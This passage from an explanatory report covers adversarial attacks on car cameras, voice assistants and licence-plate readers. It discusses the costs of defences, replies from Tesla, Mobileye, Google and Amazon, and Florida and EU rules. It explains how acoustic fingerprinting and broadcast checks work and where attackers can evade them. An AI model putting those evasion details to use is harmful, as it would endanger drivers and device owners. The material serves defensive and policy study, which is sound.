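$$93.7-8.0\,a>99.2-22.6\,a\quad\Longrightarrow\quad a>\frac{5.5}{14.6}\approx 38\%$$

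No road has that many altered signs. Even if every patch fooled the normal network and the defended one reached only its guaranteed 60%, the defence would break even if about 8% of signs were altered. But this calculation treats all errors as equal, and an attacker would choose the sign whose misreading does the most harm. A manufacturer might reasonably use such a defence for stop signs but not for parking signs.

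Masking can also impair detection. When simulated people wore a random texture, SAC reduced Faster R-CNN's score from 88.5 to 48.5 by hiding many people who were not trying to evade detection. In a car, that could mean failing to brake for a pedestrian in a boldly patterned shirt. PAD takes 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for driving because a car at 50 km/h travels more than 400 metres in that time. The delay could be acceptable to an investigator searching stored footage.

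For a voice assistant, the main drawback is that it would sometimes reject its owner's commands. At Meng and colleagues' rate for familiar users, a household that gives 20 commands a day would have one wrongly rejected about every two weeks. Guests' commands would probably be rejected more often. A loudspeaker check would also block people who speak through an electronic communication aid, unless the maker provided an exception.

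None of these defence tests ran inside a commercial camera, car or voice assistant. Meng and colleagues used development boards because recordings from commercial smart speakers are hard to obtain. Manufacturers may already use some of these methods, but outsiders cannot tell. Manufacturers could run adaptive attacks on their own models, with the defence on and off, and publish both attack success rates and the false alarm rate without disclosing how the product works.

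## Responses by manufacturers, operators and lawmakers

Manufacturers rarely publish how they respond to attacks, so most of what outsiders know comes from press statements and from researchers who examined the products later. Lawmakers have acted against people who interfere with cameras and have begun to set duties for companies that build recognition systems.

### Tesla's reply to Keen

Besides the wiper and lane tests, Keen's 2019 report described how the team took remote control of a Tesla's steering. In a statement quoted in FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road*, Tesla said it had fixed the steering flaw with security updates in 2017 and 2018, before Keen reported it. An update can fix an ordinary software flaw like this one. Tesla announced no change in response to the other two tests. It objected that Keen had artificially altered the car's surroundings,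 and said the lane result was "not a realistic concern" because the driver can override Autopilot at any time.

Tesla responded to the wiper attack by pointing out that nobody drives with a television in front of the windscreen, that its manual described the automatic wipers as a beta function, and that drivers could switch to the manual setting (Electrek, *Hackers show how Tesla Autopilot can be tricked*). This is a fair answer, since wipers on a dry windscreen do little harm.

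The answer on the lane test is weaker. Every physical attack artificially alters the car's surroundings, so that description doesn't distinguish realistic attacks from unrealistic ones. Enrique Dans, a professor of information systems quoted by FreightWaves, compared the stickers to a booby trap and doubted that a manufacturer could set a proper limit for such interference. Whoever lays a trap is to blame for it, but the manufacturer may still be able to limit the damage, for example by making the car reject any lane that leads into oncoming traffic.

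Driver supervision is a real safeguard, and it worked in McAfee's test, where the driver braked. How well it works depends on how much time the driver has. If a car starts to swerve with a steady sideways acceleration *a*, then after a time *t* it has moved sideways by

$$s=\tfrac{1}{2}\,a\,t^{2}$$

A car accelerating sideways at 3 metres per second squared moves about 2.5 metres during a reaction time of 1.3 seconds. In the middle of an ordinary lane, it has less than a metre on either side, so even an attentive driver would start to correct the steering only after the car had left its lane. A driver who looked up a second later would find the car on the oncoming side. The car would probably give no warning, because its lane recognition system had detected a lane with high confidence. Drivers have more time to respond to a misread speed limit, because at the same rate of acceleration a car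 needs more than seven seconds to get from 35 to 85 mph.

Tesla's argument also assumes that the driver is paying attention, but investigators named distraction as a primary cause of the Autopilot crashes into emergency vehicles. The argument fails for driverless cars, so their operators need another check on the camera, such as a map or a second kind of sensor.

### Replies to McAfee

McAfee told Tesla about the altered speed limit sign on 27 September 2019 and Mobileye on 3 October, more than four months before publishing. According to McAfee, both companies were grateful, but neither expressed a plan to fix the existing system. Mobileye said newer versions of its camera dealt with the problem.

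Mobileye's public statement resembled Tesla's reply to Keen. In *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1*, Beene (2020) reports that Mobileye said it had designed the camera to assist a human driver, not for autonomous driving. It said driverless cars would also use other data, such as maps built from many cars' observations. A map that lists the limit as 35 mph would expose a sign that seems to read 85, though the map could be out of date at roadworks. Tesla did not answer Beene's questions.

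Cars with the old cameras remained on the road. Stumpf (2020), in *Here’s What’s Really Going on in That Video of a Tesla*, estimated that around 50,000 Teslas were vulnerable to this trick. He also estimated that up to 5.7 million vehicles from all makers had the same chip, by subtracting the 3 million vehicles that already had Mobileye's technology in 2014 from the 8.7 million chips shipped by the time the next generation appeared. The larger figure is only a rough upper limit. Some of those chips may have been of other generations, nobody had reported testing the other makes, and a misread sign affects a car's speed only if its cruise control uses the reading.

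### What anonymity protects

Wang and colleagues did not name the car that failed their sign tests, as part of an agreement with the manufacturers. They report no reply from any manufacturer and no fix.

Such an agreement protects owners from copycat attacks. It may also make a manufacturer more willing to talk to researchers, because the researchers do not threaten its sales. The protection can matter for years, since a car's camera can stay in use for over a decade and its maker may be unable to update it.

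But anonymity also has drawbacks. Because McAfee named the Teslas, their owners could avoid the cruise control function that used the sign reading. Owners of the anonymous car can't do this, and buyers can't take the weakness into account. The manufacturer also has less reason to fix it quickly, because customers don't know which car is affected.

A safety regulator has a similar problem. It can't test the car, look for related complaints or consider a recall unless the researchers or the company tell it which car is affected. Wang and colleagues say they informed the manufacturers but do not mention a regulator. Telling the regulator confidentially would solve much of this problem without helping an attacker. The researchers could also agree on a date after which they may name the car publicly, as is common with software flaws. Cars are replaced slowly, which is a reason to set a later date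 but hardly a reason to withhold the name permanently.

### Google's block and Burger King's second version

Google responded much faster to the Burger King advertisement that set off Google Home speakers in April 2017. According to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *New Burger King ad triggers viewers Google Home devices* (2017), the advertisement stopped working after roughly three hours. The speakers still lit up when it played but did not answer. They evidently still recognised the wake phrase, so the block must have acted at a later stage, probably on Google's servers.

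Google did not explain its method. Silicon Republic's *OK Google, did Burger King just give you a flame-grilled burn?* noted that the speakers still answered when their owners asked similar questions, and suggested that Google might have blocked the specific recording. This fits what happened that same evening, when Burger King broadcast versions with altered sound that it said "100% triggered" the speakers. The figure comes from the advertiser, but if the new versions worked at all, Google had blocked only one recording, and other ads could still trigger the speakers.

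Roberts (2017), in *Burger King's Scheme to Turn On Google Home*, concluded that apparently nothing in American law prevented another company from doing the same. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, had earlier asked the Federal Trade Commission to examine whether always-listening devices broke wiretapping or consumer protection law, but the agency had declined to open an investigation.

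### How Amazon recognises a broadcast

Amazon has explained its own method, acoustic fingerprinting, in some detail. A fingerprint is a compact description of one recording, which the system can compare with what a microphone picks up. According to VentureBeat, Amazon based its version on classic algorithms such as one that Jaap Haitsma and Ton Kalker published in 2002. The software divides the sound into short overlapping time windows and measures the energy in each of a series of frequency bands. It then turns each block of two neighbouring bands and two successive windows into a single bit:

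$$b(n,m)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \big[E(n,m)-E(n,m{+}1)\big]-\big[E(n{-}1,m)-E(n{-}1,m{+}1)\big]>0\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here *E*(*n*, *m*) is the logarithm of the energy in band *m* during window *n*. The bit is 1 if the difference between the two bands has grown since the previous window, and 0 otherwise.

This makes the fingerprint robust to ordinary playback. A louder television adds the same amount to every *E*, which cancels out. A small loudspeaker that weakens the bass changes a given band by the same amount in both windows, so that cancels too. Echoes and background noise flip some bits, so the software accepts two fingerprints as a match if the share of differing bits is small enough. Unrelated recordings would differ in about half their bits by chance.

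The same property explains why fingerprinting cannot stop a new recording. The bits describe how the energy in one performance rises and falls. Another actor, or the same actor in another take, produces a different fingerprint because the timing and emphasis differ. The method tests only whether the system has received this recording before, not whether a sound comes from a loudspeaker or whether the owner wants the command carried out.

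Amazon stores a small set of fingerprints on the speaker itself and a larger set on its servers. To catch broadcasts that Amazon did not know about in advance, the servers also compare each request with some of the others arriving at about the same time. If the audio matches requests from at least two other customers, the system treats it as a possible broadcast. Amazon has said that this prevents 80% to 90% of devices from responding (Fortune, 2018; VentureBeat, 2019). At that rate, if an unexpected broadcast woke a million speakers, 100,000 to 200,000 would still respond.

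Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, independently checked part of this by gaining full control of a first-generation Echo. It stored 50 fingerprints, mostly of current advertisements for Amazon products, and received about 40 new ones each week. It also falsely reported matches for advertisements that were not in its database. If an owner's command triggered a false match, the speaker would ignore the command. The Echo also regularly uploaded its matches, and the researchers warned that Amazon could use these to build profiles of what people watch.

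The system works best with advertisers who cooperate. In *Audio Fingerprinting*, Amazon asks them to submit the final sound of a television advertisement at least 12 business days before it airs, with distinguishable sound for three seconds before and after the wake word. Amazon does not guarantee that its measures will work for advertisements that play on an Alexa device. An attacker would not submit a clip in advance. The check on simultaneous requests could not detect a hidden command played in one home, because the command would not match requests from two other customers. The check might catch a hidden command in a live broadcast, but one in a song that people stream at different times would be harder to recognise.

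Amazon has also worked on recognising when sound comes from a loudspeaker, which does not require a known recording. *How Alexa Is Learning to Ignore TV, Radio, and Other Media Players*, from Amazon Science, describes a neural network that combines the frequencies of a sound with its arrival times at an Echo's seven microphones. The arrival times help because a television's sound always comes from the same place, while people tend to move around. In tests, the network recognised all media audio that included singing, but only 76% of media audio that was speech alone. The result for singing is encouraging for defending against commands hidden in songs. However, a speaker that ignored everything while music was playing would also miss its owner's commands, and the tests did not include adversarial clips.

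### Florida's licence plate law

Florida has made it a crime in some circumstances to interfere with a recognition system. Two sections of its law, in force in their present form since 1 October 2025, are relevant to the patterns Benn Jordan designed to confuse license plate readers.

The older one, section 320.061 in the Florida Senate's *2025 Florida Statutes* (2025), forbids attaching any material "onto or around" a plate that interferes with the "legibility, angular visibility, or detectability of any feature or detail", or with the ability to record one. The 2025 amendment left this wording almost unchanged but made a knowing violation a crime. A violation had previously been a traffic infraction with a base fine of $60.

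The Florida Senate's *License plate obscuring device prohibited; penalties* (2025) sets out the new section 320.262, which covers devices designed or adapted to be installed on a vehicle for purposes such as swapping or flipping plates, or interfering with the detection or recording of a plate's "primary features or details". The maximum penalties in the table come from *Offenses Involving Motor Vehicles* (2025), an official analysis of the bill by the Florida House of Representatives.

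| Conduct | Offence | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Knowingly attaching material that interferes with reading, detecting or recording a plate | Second-degree misdemeanor | 60 days in jail and $500 |
| Buying or possessing an obscuring device | Second-degree misdemeanor | 60 days in jail and $500 |
| Making, selling or distributing one | First-degree misdemeanor | One year in jail and $1,000 |
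| Using one to help commit a crime or avoid arrest for it | Third-degree felony | Five years in prison and $5,000 |

The dispute is about patterns that leave the plate readable to people. The right-to-repair campaigner Louis Rossmann argued that Florida had effectively criminalised tools that challenge surveillance, even when anyone can still read the plate and nobody uses the tools to commit a crime. Carscoops, which reported his criticism, thought the law broad enough to cover Jordan's pattern because it refers to recording as well as legibility. The article places the phrase "any feature" in the definition of a device, but the enacted definition covers only primary features, and the broader wording is in section 320.061.

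That section also fits a printed pattern more naturally, because a sticker is clearly a material on a plate but less clearly a "manual, electronic, or mechanical device". A pattern that stops a plate reader from finding the plate interferes with detectability in the ordinary sense of the word. The defence could reply that the camera did record the plate, since its photograph shows every character, and only the software failed to read it. The statute leaves unclear whether "record" means taking the picture or storing the number.

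The two sections also treat ineffective patterns differently. Section 320.061 requires actual interference, so a sticker that has no effect on any plate reader may not violate it. The other section defines a device by its purpose, so a court that accepted a sticker as a device could convict its owner even if the sticker never worked.

When Marsey (2025) reviewed the case law in *Navigating Florida's License Plate Visibility Statutes*, no Florida court had decided what counts as obstruction under section 320.061. Appeal courts ruled in 1997 and 2019 that frames covering minor wording on a plate were legal, but those cases concerned a different section, which requires a plate to be legible at 100 feet. The rulings help a driver with a dealer's frame more than one whose sticker is meant to defeat a camera. Marsey also warns that police may not take a driver into custody for obstruction, a misdemeanor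 under section 320.061, unless it was created in their presence, and should normally issue a criminal citation instead.

The state's highway safety department has since interpreted the law narrowly for frames. Its memo to police forces, *Obscured License Plates* (Kerner, 2025), states that a frame is legal if it leaves the plate number and the registration decal visible and officers can identify the state. WIOD's *Florida Officials Clarify New License Plate Obscuring Law* (2025) mentions automated readers in its account of the department's guidance, but the memo refers only to law enforcement. Neither the memo nor the bill analysis mentions computed patterns. The further reading listed in the analysis is about plate flippers and a driver who hid his plate at toll stations, so lawmakers may not have had machine learning in mind.

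### What European law requires of manufacturers

Florida's law applies to the person who attaches the pattern, while the European Union's AI Act puts duties on the companies that provide AI systems. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its fifth paragraph, reproduced by activeMind.legal, names adversarial examples and requires technical solutions to include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for them.

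These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI built into products such as machinery, the new date is 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, was to give companies access to the necessary technical standards first, which are still being developed.

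Article 15 also covers fewer of the products in these experiments than its wording might suggest. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that identify people at a distance, such as watchlist cameras, but not systems that only confirm a claimed identity, such as phone locks. The list does not name voice assistants or plate readers. Under Article 2(2) of the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 15 does not directly bind vehicles covered by the EU's vehicle approval rules. Instead, the Commission has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes further rules for vehicles.

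### Vehicle cybersecurity rules and standards

UN Regulation 155, adopted in 2020, already applies to cars in the EU and many other countries. A manufacturer must show the approval authority that it has a system for managing cybersecurity throughout a vehicle's life. It has to assess the risks, take proportionate measures, test them and monitor new threats. The authority checks a sample of these measures on a vehicle. The regulation's list of threats includes manipulating the information a sensor collects, and gives the example of a magnet held near a gearbox sensor. A sticker on a road sign could arguably fall under the same heading, but the list as adopted does not mention adversarial examples. The regulation does not apply in the United States, so it did not govern American sales of the cars that Wang and colleagues tested.

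Several international standards address the safety and security of road vehicles. ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity engineering. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but its abilities are insufficient, such as a camera that misreads a worn sign. It excludes deliberate attacks, although an attack may exploit the same weakness. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of AI and calls for evidence to support developers' safety claims. These standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

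### Managing a risk and passing a test

All these rules and standards require or recommend a process, but none sets a pass mark for any particular attack. Suppose the maker of a watchlist camera finds that a printed pattern defeats it in 30% of trials. Once Article 15 applies, the maker will have to take appropriate measures against such patterns, but the article sets no maximum attack success rate. Its second paragraph, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, only requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods of measurement. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify shortcomings in these provisions and hope to inform the development of such methods.

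A standardized test would work more like a crash test. It would specify the kinds of attack, the car's speed, the lighting and the number of runs, and set a maximum failure rate. Buyers and regulators could compare the results, which they cannot do with a manufacturer's confidential risk assessment. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor quoted by Beene, called in 2020 for a "vision test" of this sort for autonomous cars.

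Such a test would be expensive, because a convincing result would take dozens of runs past each altered sign. If the test patterns were published, manufacturers could also train their models on them and pass without becoming much safer against new ones. Some laboratory defences had a similar weakness and did well only against patches designed without the defence in mind. An approval authority could reduce this problem by keeping its patterns secret and replacing them regularly, but it would need staff who can design attacks. A test would be more useful as an addition to a duty to manage risk than as a replacement, because that duty can cover attacks unforeseen when the rule was written.
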